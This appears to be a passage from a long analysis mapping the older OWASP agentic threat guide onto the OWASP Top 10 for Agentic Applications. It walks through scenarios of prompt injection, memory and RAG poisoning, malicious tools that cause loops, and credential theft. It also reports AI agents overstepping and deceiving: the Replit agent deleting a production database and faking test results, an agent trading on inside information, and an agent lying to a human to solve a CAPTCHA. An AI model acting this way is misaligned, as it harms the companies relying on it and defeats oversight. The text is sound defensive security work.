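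It is harder to decide how specifically to describe a goal. If the booking system's goal is "make a reservation", then booking 500 seats is only tool misuse. If its goal is "reserve one seat", an analyst could say that the goal changed as well. The definition of ASI01 makes this worse by including task selection and decision pathways, since choosing a tool and filling in its parameters are also decisions. Li and colleagues' ASI01 rule has the same problem because it counts an expansion of the task's scope as a sign of hijacking.

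The most workable reading is that the goal means whatever the agent was trying to achieve when it made the call, while the details of the call fall under ASI02. An analyst needs a record of the agent's reasoning to apply this reading, because the final tool call alone won't show whether the agent was carrying out the user's request badly or following someone else's.

Giving one incident two codes can still be useful because the codes call for different fixes. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP's advice for ASI01 includes checking what the user and the agent intend before a high-impact action, while its advice for ASI02 includes approval for individual actions and controls on what can leave the system. A company hit by the email attack would want both, in case the first fails. Some of the advice overlaps, though, as OWASP recommends least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs)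 under both categories. The two categories are therefore useful for describing the stages of an attack, but not for sorting incidents into separate groups.

### Why running code has its own category

Running code is a use of a tool, and OWASP describes code generation in the guide as an area of tool misuse that needs more attention. It still gave code execution its own number, T11, and later its own category, ASI05. OWASP does not defend this choice at length in the guide, but the guide's scenarios suggest a reason.

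Most tools do a limited number of things. A calendar tool can create, change and delete appointments, so its developer can work out roughly how badly an agent might misuse it. A tool that runs code can do anything the code can do on that machine, and an attacker may decide what the code contains. Knowing that an agent has permission to use such a tool therefore helps the developer very little in predicting what will happen.

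The code can also do its damage later, when another program runs it. In the guide's main scenario for T11, an attacker manipulates an agent that helps run a company's servers. The agent writes scripts for Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from written instructions, and the scripts contain hidden commands that extract secrets and switch off logging. Writing scripts is part of the agent's job, and the harm comes when Terraform runs them, so a check on the agent's own tool calls could miss it.

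These features call for some defences of their own. For T11, OWASP recommends that a person review generated code before it runs with elevated privileges. For ASI05, Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP also recommends keeping agents from acting directly on production systems and checking code before it gets there. Those measures would make little sense for a calendar tool. But OWASP also recommends sandboxes, which are isolated places to run programs, for tool misuse, so the defences only partly justify the separate category.

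ASI05 also gives broader examples than T11, including installing unverified or malicious packages (ready-made code from outside, so also a supply chain issue) and harmful code that the model hallucinates. Resilient Cyber links the category to vibe coding, in which people describe the program they want and let a model write it and often run it. A developer who lets an agent install packages unattended can therefore be exposed without writing any unsafe code. The spread of vibe coding tools probably strengthened the case for a separate entry.

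Hallucinated code doesn't fit ASI05 well, because its definition still begins with attackers and a model can invent harmful code without an attacker. OWASP removed the attacker from the definition of tool misuse (ASI02) but kept it here. If an agent's own faulty command wipes a disk, a strict reader would have to classify the incident under ASI02, even though the harm came from running code.

One of the guide's scenarios for T11 doesn't fit ASI05. An attacker gives an email agent ambiguous instructions that make it leak messages through POP3, a standard method of fetching email. The agent misuses its access to the mailbox but doesn't write or run malicious code, so the scenario now belongs in ASI02. Moving it makes ASI05 slightly more coherent than T11, but T11 still counts as a threat that kept its own category.

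The boundary between ASI02 and ASI05 is hardest to draw for shell tools. An agent authorised to use a shell is expected to run commands, so a malicious command is both an unsafe use of a legitimate tool and unexpected code. The definitions set no order of precedence. ASI05 is the more informative category when an attacker supplied the command, because it directs the company to isolation and code review. If the agent only chose the wrong ordinary command, ASI02 is enough.

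### Why OWASP added "context" to memory

T1's definition already mentions exploiting the agent's context, and one of its scenarios is called "context window exploitation". In it, an attacker spreads requests over several sessions so that the agent no longer has the earlier ones in view, fails to recognise an attempt to gain privileges and eventually grants administrator access. The attacker puts no false data into the agent's memory, so the scenario never fitted T1's definition well. It fits the name of ASI06 better, and Resilient Cyber lists context window manipulation among OWASP's examples for the new category.

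The larger addition is retrieved content. In the guide, OWASP left RAG to LLM08, but not consistently. In one of the scenarios for T2, an attacker inserts crafted content into a vector database, the kind of store that RAG systems search, and OWASP describes this as poisoning the agent's long-term memory. Whether the guide covered this attack therefore depended on whether the developer called the database memory or a knowledge base.

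ASI06 removes that inconsistency by widening T1 to cover both. Its examples include poisoned RAG stores and embeddings (the numerical form in which such stores hold text), contexts that several users share, and bad content that spreads from one agent to another. Saved notes and retrieved documents end up in the same context window, so an attacker can get the same effect through either.

The guide's scenario about an expense agent shows the older form of the attack. An attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims. The agent flags them at first but gradually learns to treat them as normal, and keeps approving them in later runs. Under ASI06, planting a false reimbursement rule in the documents the agent searches would be enough on its own.

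The wider name overlaps with ASI01. Everything an agent reads becomes part of its context, so the name, taken literally, would cover any prompt injection. The definition avoids this by referring to effects on *future* reasoning, and Resilient Cyber explains that it concerns stored and retrievable information. An agent obeying an email once falls under ASI01. If it saves the instruction and follows it again next week, ASI06 applies too.

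The two categories are easiest to tell apart when the poisoned content is a false fact rather than an instruction. In another of the guide's scenarios, an attacker corrupts the refund policy in a memory shared by several customer service agents. The agents still try to settle refunds correctly but pay the wrong amounts because they rely on the corrupted policy. Their goal hasn't changed, so only ASI06 applies. If the attacker had planted an instruction to send customer records to an outside address, the goal would have changed too, and ASI01 lists poisoned outside data as one way an agent's goal can be changed.

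OWASP's defences also favour the narrower reading of "context". Those in Resilient Cyber's summary include checking what an agent writes to memory, separating one user's session from another's and allowing only authenticated, curated sources. All of these protect content that persists long enough to check or remove. They would do little against a malicious web page that an agent reads once and does not store.

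## Which threats were merged or widened into a broader category?

Three agentic categories each combine two older threats. Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) covers Privilege Compromise (T3) and Identity Spoofing & Impersonation (T9). Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) covers Overwhelming Human in the Loop (T10) and Human Manipulation (T15). Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors (T7) and Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems (T13). Cascading Failures (ASI08) grew out of Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5) but covers far more. These pairings come from the reconstructed table.

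Two of the three mergers have a precedent in the threat guide. In version 1.1, OWASP sorts its countermeasures into six playbooks. T3 and T9 share a playbook on identity and privileges, and T10 and T15 share one on human reviewers. The third pair is split, with T7 in the playbook on goal manipulation and T13 in the one on attacks on groups of agents. OWASP probably didn't arrange the playbooks to match the agentic list when it updated the guide, because it would likely have put T7 and T13 together too.

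### Stolen identities and excess permissions

Access control involves authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what they may do. T9 mostly covers authentication failures, and T3 covers authorisation failures.

Scenarios in the threat guide show how T3 and T9 differ. In one for T3, an attacker persuades an agent to take temporary administrator rights for supposed troubleshooting, then uses a misconfiguration to keep them. The agent is acting as itself, but with rights it shouldn't have. In one for T9, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to enter company systems as that agent. The token may grant only the rights the agent needs, but the attacker is using them.

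The merger makes sense because agents usually work through non-human identities, such as service accounts and API keys. A single key often both identifies the calling account and determines what it may do, so anyone who holds the key gets the account's identity and its permissions. In Sotiropoulos's GitHub example, one leak gives the second agent both the first agent's identity and its excessive permissions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also connect the two when they explain ASI03, writing that leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

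OWASP adds that these service accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a user's login session. A company can check a person at each login, but a service account may run for months without such a check, so a stolen key or an unnecessary permission can go unnoticed.

ASI03 doesn't cover all of T9, though. In one of the guide's examples, agents manage home security cameras. Under T3, an attacker tricks the agent into activating emergency access, which gives the attacker more control over the devices. Under T9, a malicious agent imitates a trusted security assistant, sends false "all clear" signals and blocks real alerts. The imitator needs no extra permissions, because the other agents only have to believe it. ASI03's definition is about cached credentials, inherited roles and delegated authority, and the imitator uses none of these, so the attack fits ASI07 (Insecure Inter-Agent Communication)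 better.

Another T9 example fits neither category. Hidden instructions make an enterprise copilot corrupt customer records, and OWASP treats this as identity spoofing because the company's systems attribute the changes to the user. But the user had given the copilot permission to edit those records, and nobody stole or forged a credential. In the agentic list, this fits more naturally under goal hijack (ASI01) and misuse of a legitimate tool (ASI02).

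The main distinction lost in the merger is whether the agent itself did anything. OWASP points out that someone who steals an agent's identity can access the company's services directly, bypassing the agent's conversational interface and guardrails. The agent may be idle at the time, whereas in a case of excess permission it carries out the harmful action. An analyst who sees only "ASI03" on an incident report can't tell whether to examine the agent's reasoning or its account's login records.

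The countermeasures for both threats remain, and some work against both. Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief and also stop an agent from accumulating rights it needed only once. Sotiropoulos recommends tokens tied to a particular workflow and repeated authorisation checks, which help in the same two ways.

Other measures help with only one of the threats. For T3, OWASP recommends granular permissions, audits of privileged operations and a ban on delegation between agents outside predefined workflows, but these don't stop a thief with a valid token from doing whatever the token allows. For T9, it recommends stronger identity checks and a second model to detect behaviour that is unusual for the agent, but a correctly identified agent with too many permissions still passes the identity check. A company therefore needs both sets of measures to cover ASI03 fully, and the merged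 name does little to show when one is missing.

### From spreading falsehoods to spreading faults

T5 begins when a model produces a false but believable statement, which agents trust more as they reuse it. A single agent may save the statement to memory and later recall it as fact, or build on it while reviewing its own work. In a multi-agent system, another agent may accept it as true. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it.

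ASI08 widens the earlier threat from the spread of false statements to the spread of faults in general. Adversa AI quotes a description of the category as concerning "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin".

In the first, a user asks to transfer $100, and a planning agent changes the amount to $1,000. A transfer agent prepares the larger payment. A compliance agent checks the original amount against a $500 limit and approves it, and a risk agent relies on that approval. The system sends $1,000 six seconds after the request. This case meets both definitions because a false figure starts the cascade and the later agents accept it.

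In the other case, an approval agent waits for a validation agent, which is waiting for approval. The process stops even though neither agent has stated anything false. Only ASI08 covers this case. Adversa AI also describes cascades that begin with a corrupted tool, a changed configuration setting or a model whose behaviour has shifted. None of these needs an attacker, although T5's name includes the word "attacks".

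The widening brings agents closer to ordinary distributed computing, where engineers have long dealt with cascading failures. Adversa AI compares cascades among agents to network routing loops and floods of database replication, but argues that agents make the problem worse because they exchange loosely structured language. A receiving program can reject a malformed message, but "the price should be 1000" looks valid even if the sender meant 100.

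ASI08 leaves out part of T5. In one of the guide's scenarios for T5, an attacker gets an agent to call API addresses that don't exist, and data leaks as a result. This is a single mistake by a single agent, so it was an odd fit for a threat with "cascading" in its name, and ASI08 does not include it. Apart from the hallucinated code in ASI05, a model's false statements now have no agentic category unless they spread. For those that don't spread, a reader has to go back to LLM09:2025, Misinformation.

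It is less clear whether ASI08 covers faults within a single agent. In another T5 scenario, an attacker inserts false product details into a sales agent's answers, and these build up in its memory and logs, making later conversations steadily less accurate. The definition of ASI08 on Sotiropoulos's overview slide requires a fault to pass between "interlinked agents", which would leave this case to ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning). The description that Adversa AI quotes also includes faults that spread across sessions or workflows, so ASI08 would cover it too.

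It is unclear how far or how fast a fault must spread to count as a cascade. According to SC Media, a trade publication, OWASP's signs of a cascade include rapid propagation, feedback loops and spread between tenants (separate customers who share a system). Adversa AI also counts cascades that take days or weeks, which would show few of the signs a monitoring team would look for.

The recommended defences have changed along with the subject. For T5, OWASP focuses on whether information is true. It recommends checking claims against several sources, recording where each piece of knowledge came from, and restoring an earlier version of the agent's memory after an error. For ASI08, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* focuses on containment. It recommends isolating agents from each other, issuing credentials only when needed, and putting circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the one that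 acts. A circuit breaker cuts a connection when something looks wrong, so that the fault can't spread.

A company still needs the older defences. In the $1,000 transfer, a circuit breaker that watched for errors would not have tripped, because every agent reported success. Comparing the final payment with the user's request would have caught the mistake. However, OWASP warns that running a second check on everything an agent generates has the same scaling problem as human review. ASI06 keeps part of T5's defence by calling for checks on what an agent writes to memory, but these do little about a false figure that passes directly from one agent to the next.

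PointGuard AI's list also includes tamper-evident logs, which investigators need to find the agent that started a cascade. T8 (Repudiation & Untraceability) is about the lack of such logs, so this shared defence may be another reason for the link that Adversa AI reports between T8 and ASI08.

### Tired reviewers and deceived ones

T10 and T15 both concern the person who is supposed to catch an agent's mistakes. Companies often let an agent prepare a payment or a configuration change but require a human to approve it. If an attacker can get the human to approve the wrong one, the system's other controls may not matter.

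Under T15 the person believes something false, like the user who trusts a copilot's altered bank details, while under T10 the person may only be worn out. In OWASP's example about employee expenses, an attacker uses prompt injection to generate thousands of low-priority approval requests, and exhausted reviewers then approve high-value fraudulent claims without checking them properly. Each request might describe its claim accurately.

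ASI09's definition is much closer to T15. It describes attackers who exploit "over-trust" through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations, and it doesn't mention the number of requests. The omission is surprising because Sotiropoulos lists the scaling of human oversight among the new risks that agents bring.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* lists several of these failures as separate threats. One is approval fatigue, as when a five-agent workflow turns a single operation into five approval requests. Another is approval screens that hide risk, such as a button marked "Update customer record" that changes a production database directly. A third is requests that go through automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker can submit one on a Friday and have it run before anyone returns on Monday. The paper's threats come from an AI-assisted exercise, with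 an initial review by one certified professional, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. They are still useful for testing how much of the problem ASI09 covers. The last column below is inferred from the definition.

| How the approval fails | Closest older threat | Does ASI09 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives a false assurance, and the reviewer believes it. | T15 | Yes |
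| The reviewer has too many requests and stops reading them. | T10 | Only if approving without reading counts as trust |
| The screen hides what the action will do. | T10 | Partly, if the agent's description is deceptive |
| An attacker makes the agent look unreliable, and the reviewer no longer knows what to believe. | T10 | No, because the problem is too little trust |
| Nobody answers, and the system approves the request by default. | T10, loosely | No, because no human acts |

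The fourth row comes from "Trust Mechanism Subversion", one of the threat guide's scenarios for T10. An attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies until reviewers become unsure of their decisions and oversight becomes less effective. This is the reverse of what ASI09 describes, so T10 has merged into ASI09 only if ASI09 is read broadly. Otherwise, T10 has no category of its own. T15 is almost unchanged.

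The definitions also differ over whether ASI09 requires an attacker. T15 and the definition on Sotiropoulos's overview slide both involve one. The security company Tenable (2025) instead describes agents whose polished, confident explanations mislead people into approving dangerous or erroneous actions, which would include mistakes that no attacker caused. This wider reading is more useful to a company, since a clerk who approves a wrong payment needs the same help whether or not somebody planted the error.

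The difference between fatigue and deception matters most when a company chooses its defences. For fatigue (T10), OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals, limiting notifications and sharing the work among reviewers. These measures give reviewers time to think, but they don't stop a convincing lie. For deception (T15), it recommends filtering manipulated responses, restricting the agent's tools and limiting its ability to show links, which would do little for a reviewer who has too many accurate requests to check.

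Some measures help with one problem and worsen the other. The shared playbook in version 1.1 recommends AI-generated summaries so that reviewers can decide faster. This would help a tired reviewer, but a summary is also one more AI output to trust, and ASI09's definition includes "fake explainability" as a method of attack. If the compromised agent also writes the summary, the attacker controls both the request and its explanation. An independent summariser would reduce that risk, though it could still repeat false information from a source it shares with the agent.

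Sotiropoulos's summary of countermeasures recommends approval for each action to constrain agents. This gives a person more chances to notice a deception, but it also produces the flood of requests described in T10. No item in the summary addresses reviewers' workload. A company that works from ASI09 alone could easily add approval steps until its reviewers stop reading the requests.

### Compromised agents and misaligned ones

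T13 covers malicious or compromised agents that get inside a multi-agent system and exploit the trust between its members. For example, a compromised human resources agent grants fraudulent salary increases and uses its access to the payroll system to trigger the payments. T7 covers agents that pursue their objectives by harmful or deceptive means. In one scenario, an agent obtains confidential information about a company merger and illegally trades shares on it.

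Both kinds of agent have legitimate access and may look normal while they do harm, which is why ASI10's definition compares them to insider threats. Snyk, a software security company, notes that a rogue agent's actions can each look reasonable even when the overall pattern is dangerous. A control that checks actions one by one could therefore miss both kinds.

In ASI10, OWASP also dropped T13's restriction to systems with several agents. Teams with one agent skip T13 in the guide's questionnaire, but the Replit case, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues give as their example of ASI10, involved one agent. A team that ruled out T13 because it has one agent may still be exposed to ASI10.

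ASI10 no longer separates compromised agents, which do harm because someone interfered with them, from misaligned agents, which do harm without any interference. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, the category covers the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent has begun to diverge, but not the initial intrusion. A prompt injection or a tampered component can start the process, but an agent counts as rogue because of how it acts afterwards.

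There is a practical case for classifying rogue agents by behaviour and ignoring the cause. When an agent starts deleting files, responders usually don't know why, and they have to stop it before they can find out. They can assign a category based on behaviour immediately. The first countermeasures are also the same whatever the cause, since OWASP recommends isolating a rogue agent, revoking its privileges and watching for any attempt to rejoin under another identity.

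The cause also matters when the company wants to put the agent back to work. If an attacker corrupted one of its components, engineers can remove that component, replace any stolen keys and restore a clean copy. Those steps won't fix a misaligned agent. PointGuard AI describes an agent that is told to cut costs and deletes the production backups because that saves the most money. A clean copy with the same instructions and permissions could well do it again. The company would have to change the objective, add a rule that protects backups or take away the permission to delete them.

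T7's defences carry over less well than T13's. For T7, OWASP recommends training models to refuse harmful tasks and testing whether a model's answers match its behaviour. Most companies that deploy agents buy the model and can't retrain it, so that advice is hard for application builders, the list's audience, to follow. OWASP also describes the threat as at an early stage, with some published work by Anthropic and OpenAI. Monitoring an agent for drift, which Sotiropoulos recommends, could catch a change in behaviour. It's less likely to catch an agent that has pursued the wrong objective from the start, because there is no earlier good behaviour to compare it with.

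Some summaries of the list still use the release candidate's narrower definition, which leaves out misaligned agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* repeats it, and Tenable describes compromised agents that exhibit misalignment. Either version, read strictly, would exclude the Replit agent, which appears to have gone wrong by itself.

The Replit case also appears in version 1.1 of the threat guide, but under supply chain attacks. OWASP says the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. It blames poor separation between the test and production environments, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts. It mentions no attacker and no corrupted component from outside, so the supply chain label doesn't fit. T7 would have fit better because the agent both caused harm and concealed it.

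Not every T7 case belongs in ASI10, because T7 covered a mixture of cases. In the guide's copilot example, hidden instructions make the copilot email data to an attacker while giving the user a good summary as cover. The deception is the attacker's, so ASI01 describes the case better. It would become an ASI10 case if the copilot kept sending data after the company had removed the malicious email containing the instructions. Even then, an analyst would have to check the copilot's memory, because an instruction saved there would explain why it continued and make ASI06 the better category.

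Deception by the agent itself may also fall under ASI09, depending on who takes the harmful step. If an agent lies to a trader to get approval for an illegal trade, both ASI09 and ASI10 apply. A harder case is another of the guide's T7 scenarios, in which an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, and falsely claims to have impaired vision. The person takes the decisive step, but they trust what they think is another human. ASI09 covers trust in agents, so ASI10 fits better.

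*The Agent Incident Registry*'s rule for ASI10 extends the category further, to agents that an adversary operates. Such an agent may be neither compromised nor misaligned, since it does what its operator wants. T13 already covered hostile agents that an attacker introduced into someone else's system, but the registry's rule has no such restriction. A total for ASI10 could therefore include sabotaged agents, agents that went wrong on their own and agents that criminals use as tools. A researcher could separate the three using the registry's recorded reason for each classification, but not from the category code alone.

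## What happened to resource overload, untraceability and human attacks on multi-agent systems?

Three of the original fifteen threats have no category named after them in the agentic list: Resource Overload (T4), Repudiation & Untraceability (T8) and Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems (T14). Version 1.1 of the threat guide, released in the same month as the list, still describes all three in full. The agentic list scatters most of their contents across other categories and general advice, and leaves out a few parts.

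### Resource overload and its older twin

In the guide, resource overload means that an attacker deliberately exhausts an agent's computing power, memory or outside services until the system slows down or fails. Attackers have long done the same to websites in denial-of-service attacks. OWASP argues that agents are more exposed because running the model takes a lot of computing power and they may depend on several outside services. Agents can also start tasks on their own, launch further processes and bring in other agents, which can make consumption grow exponentially.

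T4 has a close counterpart in the LLM list, LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption, which concerns applications that let people use a model without effective limits. This may cause an outage or a large bill, and it may also let someone collect enough answers to copy the model. OWASP links T4 to this entry but treats the agentic version as more complex. The main difference is that an agent may turn one message into hundreds of model runs and tool calls, whereas a simple chatbot runs the model once for each message, so an attacker has to keep sending messages.

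T4 also overlaps with other threats in the guide. The "reflection loop trap" under T6 exhausts resources through endless self-analysis. In a T13 scenario, several rogue agents flood a system with task requests. In a T14 scenario, an attacker overloads security agents with high-priority tasks so that they miss real threats. An analyst could reasonably give any of these attacks two codes, one for the exhausted resources and one for the method.

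The guide has four scenarios for T4 itself. The categories below are inferred from the definitions in the agentic list.

| T4 scenario | Closest agentic category |
|---|---|
| An attacker makes an agent call an outside service so often that it uses up its quota and runs up costs. | ASI02 |
| Crafted inputs force a security agent into slow, heavy analysis, which delays its detection of real threats. | None |
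| An attacker sets many agents to work on complex decisions at once, and the whole system slows down. | None, unless one agent's failure spreads to others (ASI08) |
| Complex tasks use up memory until dependent services fail too. | ASI08, if a cascade can include services that are not agents |

OWASP's own matrix apparently links T4 to ASI02 as well. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues report in *OWASP ASI02*, a post for the AI monitoring company Galileo, that the category maps to T2, T4 and T16. They say the link to T4 covers runaway API consumption and "loop amplification", in which an agent repeats a tool call without limit. This is one of the links the reconstructed table's rule misses.

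The post is a second-hand source with some careless errors, such as code samples printed under the wrong headings. But PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI02* also lists "rate exhaustion", meaning calls at volumes that use up quotas or trigger costs, as a form of tool misuse. The two vendors' shared reading fits the definition, which includes calling costly services too often.

Bhavsar and colleagues' main illustration fits less well. They describe a Taco Bell ordering agent that ordered 18,000 glasses of water in a single session. If the agent placed one enormous order, it accepted an absurd quantity, like the guide's booking system with its 500 seats, rather than looping.

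Some of T4's countermeasures have also moved to ASI02. OWASP's advice for T4 included quotas and rate limits. In Bhavsar and colleagues' checklist for ASI02, each tool has a maximum rate, and an agent is slowed down or loses access when it reaches a limit on cost, calls or tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors bill for).

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications therefore absorbed the part of T4 that involves tool calls but dropped attacks that overload the model itself, since a difficult input can tie up an agent without any tool being misused. Companies have to go back to LLM10:2025 for those attacks.

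### How the three lists classify a $96 loop

Suppose an agent calls an outside service every 3 seconds to check whether a report is ready, and each call costs $0.01. If the report never arrives and the agent keeps checking for 8 hours overnight, it makes 9,600 calls and runs up a bill of $96. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it has permission to make every call.

LLM10:2025 is the best match on the LLM list because nothing limited the agent's use of resources. If the model decides on each retry, it also runs 9,600 times, so the real bill is higher than $96. An analyst might add LLM06:2025 (Excessive Agency) because the agent had more freedom to repeat itself than the job required.

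A strict reader would find no code in the threat guide that fits this case. The descriptions of T2 and T4 both require an attacker. T7 can arise without one, but it concerns agents that do harmful or forbidden things to reach their objectives, and this agent was only asking about a report. Most analysts would probably choose T4 anyway, because it describes the same effect.

The loop is a clear case of ASI02 in the agentic list, since Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* lists flawed planning as a cause of tool misuse. ASI08 does not apply because, according to Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, it covers defects that spread across agents, sessions or domains, and a problem confined to one agent normally belongs elsewhere. The agentic list therefore handles this accident better than the threat guide, even though only the guide has an entry for resource overload.

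The codes change with small changes to the story.

| What changes | LLM list | Threat guide | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | LLM10 | None strictly, T4 loosely | ASI02 |
| An attacker's email sets off the loop. | LLM01, LLM10 | T2, T4 | ASI02, plus ASI01 if the email changed the goal |
| An attacker makes the agent review its own plan in a loop, and it calls no tools. | LLM01, LLM10 | T4, T6 | None clearly |
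| A malicious tool keeps prompting the agent to call it again. | LLM03, LLM10 | T4, T17 | ASI02, ASI04 |
| The loop ties up a service that other agents need, and they start retrying too. | LLM10 | None strictly, T4 loosely | ASI02, ASI08 |

The self-analysis loop fits the agentic list least well. Like the others, it costs money, but it spends that money on the model's own reasoning and doesn't clearly involve a tool or the agent's goal.

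*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) demonstrates resource overload caused by malicious tools. Agents often find tools in open registries, where any provider can publish an entry, and choose them by their names, descriptions and return messages. One malicious entry can therefore change an agent's behaviour without any change to the application that runs it. The researchers wrote 14 malicious tools, spread over three servers, that led agents to repeat steps, refine their work unnecessarily or wander off the task. Token use rose by up to 142.4 times. Each call could look plausible by itself, so a check on individual calls could easily miss the attack. Settings that make the model write more concisely did not reliably prevent the loops.

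The $96 loop is hard to catch for a similar reason. It makes only 20 calls a minute, so a company that relied on a limit of 60 calls a minute would never stop it and would pay the full $96. A total budget of $10 would stop it after 1,000 calls, or 50 minutes. Besides rate limits, OWASP's playbook for T4 includes a measure of this kind, which automatically suspends a process once it has consumed more than a set amount.

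OWASP's advice for T4 also includes adaptive scaling, which adds capacity as demand rises. This keeps a service running during an overload but can increase the bill. MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, describes "cost harvesting", in which an attacker tries to harm a victim financially by inflating its use of paid computing, for example by triggering automatic scaling. T4's definition covers degraded performance and failure, and the guide mentions cost only in a scenario, so a defender who follows the definition could overlook the financial risk.

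### Did resource overload need its own category?

The best argument for leaving out resource overload is that the LLM list already covers it. OWASP expects people who build agents to use both lists, and a second entry on excessive consumption would have repeated much of LLM10:2025. ASI02 covers runaway tool calls, the part of the problem most specific to agents. The damage is also often easier to undo than in other categories. A company can absorb a $96 bill, and perhaps dispute a larger one, but it may never recover a deleted database.

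However, OWASP itself argues in the guide that agents turn overconsumption into a "more complex and systemic threat". The harm isn't always financial. In the security agent scenario, an attacker who slows the agent down gains time to act unnoticed. MITRE treats cost harvesting as a separate technique, which suggests that the subject is distinct enough to stand alone, and the 2026 edition of the LLM list ranks Unbounded Consumption higher than the 2025 edition did.

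The omission is reasonable if a company applies both lists to its agents, but riskier if it treats the agentic list as complete. Such a company will find reasons to limit tool calls, but few to limit how long a model may reason or how many agents may start at once.

PointGuard AI and Adversa AI both map ASI08 (Cascading Failures) to LLM01, LLM04 and LLM06. Neither maps it to LLM10 (Unbounded Consumption), even though OWASP says in its agentic threat guide that overload can cause cascading failures.

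### Untraceability in the threat guide

T8 applies when nobody can trace or account for an agent's actions because its records or decision-making are not transparent enough. To repudiate an action is to deny having done it, which a person can do safely if no record proves otherwise. Agents make this problem harder because they may follow several lines of reasoning and action in parallel. Even a complete list of tool calls may not show why the agent made them.

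Two of OWASP's three scenarios for T8 involve an attacker. In one, the attacker exploits weaknesses in a financial system's logging so that it records unauthorised transactions incompletely or not at all. In another, the attacker crafts interactions that make a security agent act while leaving few traces, and investigators can't reconstruct the break-in. In the third, an agent in a regulated industry produces incomplete records because of systematic logging failures, and the company can't show whether its decisions complied with the rules.

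The guide also applies T8 to the enterprise copilot. An attacker compromises the copilot through an email, and the company doesn't notice because it has no record of what the copilot did.

### Are missing logs a threat or a failed control?

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a password check or a log. The copilot example supports the view that T8 describes a failed control, since missing logs didn't cause the attack, although good logs might have shortened it.

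The $96 loop shows how missing records can worsen nearly any other failure, because people step in later. With no record of spending, the loop ran all night. If someone had been watching such a record and had stopped the agent after an hour, the same fault would have cost $12.

Much of the guide fits this view. OWASP introduces T8 by saying that it makes difficult the careful logging and tracing that the other threats require. It puts T8 in the same playbook as T6 and T7, where the last step is to make the agent's decisions traceable. The guide also lists logging as a countermeasure for tool misuse (T2), misaligned behaviour (T7) and abuse of protocols between agents (T16).

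The scenario about the regulated company supports the opposite view. Suppose a bank's agent decides 5,000 loan applications, all correctly. If the regulator asks for the reasons and the bank has no record of them, the bank may face a penalty even though nothing else went wrong. OWASP includes the scenario in its guide as a threat, although one could call it a compliance problem instead.

A separate logging category in the agentic list would also have had precedents in security practice. Repudiation is one of the six kinds of threat in STRIDE, an established threat-modelling method that OWASP mentions in the guide. The 2021 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for web applications has an entry for logging and monitoring failures.

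T8 is a failed control, but that alone cannot explain why OWASP left it out, because the Top 10 includes other missing or failed controls. Sotiropoulos's overview slide defines ASI07 as a "lack of encryption, authentication, or semantic validation" in the exchanges between agents, and ASI09 concerns people who approve harmful actions.

A better explanation may be that these controls can stop an attack before it does harm. Without authentication, an attacker can forge a message, and if a reviewer is deceived, the fraudulent payment goes through. Missing logs only help the attacker avoid being caught. This distinction explains the copilot case well, but it's less convincing for the financial system, where the fraud may be worth attempting only because nobody can trace it.

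### Observability in the agentic list

Observability means being able to tell from a system's records what it is doing and why. In the agentic list, it is mainly a defence that supports all ten categories. In his summary of countermeasures, Sotiropoulos tells companies to log everything with its provenance (where each piece of information came from) so that they can audit the system and respond quickly to incidents. He also warns them not to run agents without telemetry, the data that a system produces about its own operation.

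HUMAN Security, a vendor, pairs observability with "least agency", the principle of giving an agent only as much freedom as it needs. It says that least agency without observability reduces risk blindly, because the company can't see where the agent still does harm, and that observing an agent without limiting it is "just surveillance", because the company only watches it overreach. HUMAN Security thus presents observability as something to build in from the start, whereas T8 describes what goes wrong without it.

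For ASI02 (tool misuse), Bhavsar and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs of every tool call and every change in its parameters. They explain that the agent stays within its permissions during such an attack, so the logs show no permission violation. A company that records only denied requests would therefore have no record of even a serious attack.

Part of T8 is an identity problem, which places it in ASI03. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes an "attribution gap" for agents that lack an identity of their own. If an agent acts through a user's account, even a complete log may attribute the agent's actions to the user. Better logging alone would not solve this, because the company has to give the agent its own account before the records can show who did what.

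Another part of untraceability, an agent hiding its own traces, belongs in ASI10, since Sotiropoulos notes that a rogue agent may evade monitoring. No category obviously covers an outside attacker who tampers with an agent's records, or a company that never kept adequate ones.

OWASP therefore dropped T8 as a risk and covered it with a control instead. Adversa AI reports that OWASP links T8 to ASI08, but that link concerns a cascade's effect on the logs, so it doesn't make T8 a risk again.

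The choice makes practical sense because poor records can accompany any of the ten categories. An analyst could add an "untraceability" code to a large share of incidents, but it would explain little about what happened. Recommending logs under every category also puts the advice in front of readers who look up only one.

The drawback is that the Top 10 has no entry specifically for logging. Companies often divide up work by assigning one team or one test to each entry, so advice that applies to all ten can easily end up with no owner and no budget. OWASP has not settled whether untraceability should be listed as its own risk, since its separate scoring system, AIVSS, includes Agent Untraceability among its ten core risks.

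The way OWASP built the list may also have worked against T8. Sotiropoulos says the list draws on real incidents. An incident with poor records is hard to reconstruct, so it is less likely to become a well-known example. The cases where T8 mattered most are probably ones nobody can describe, which would make untraceability look rarer than it is.

Untraceability also makes the other categories harder to apply. Without a record of the agent's reasoning, an analyst can see that a database is gone but may have to guess whether the incident belongs under ASI01, ASI02, ASI03 or ASI10.

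### Human attacks on groups of agents

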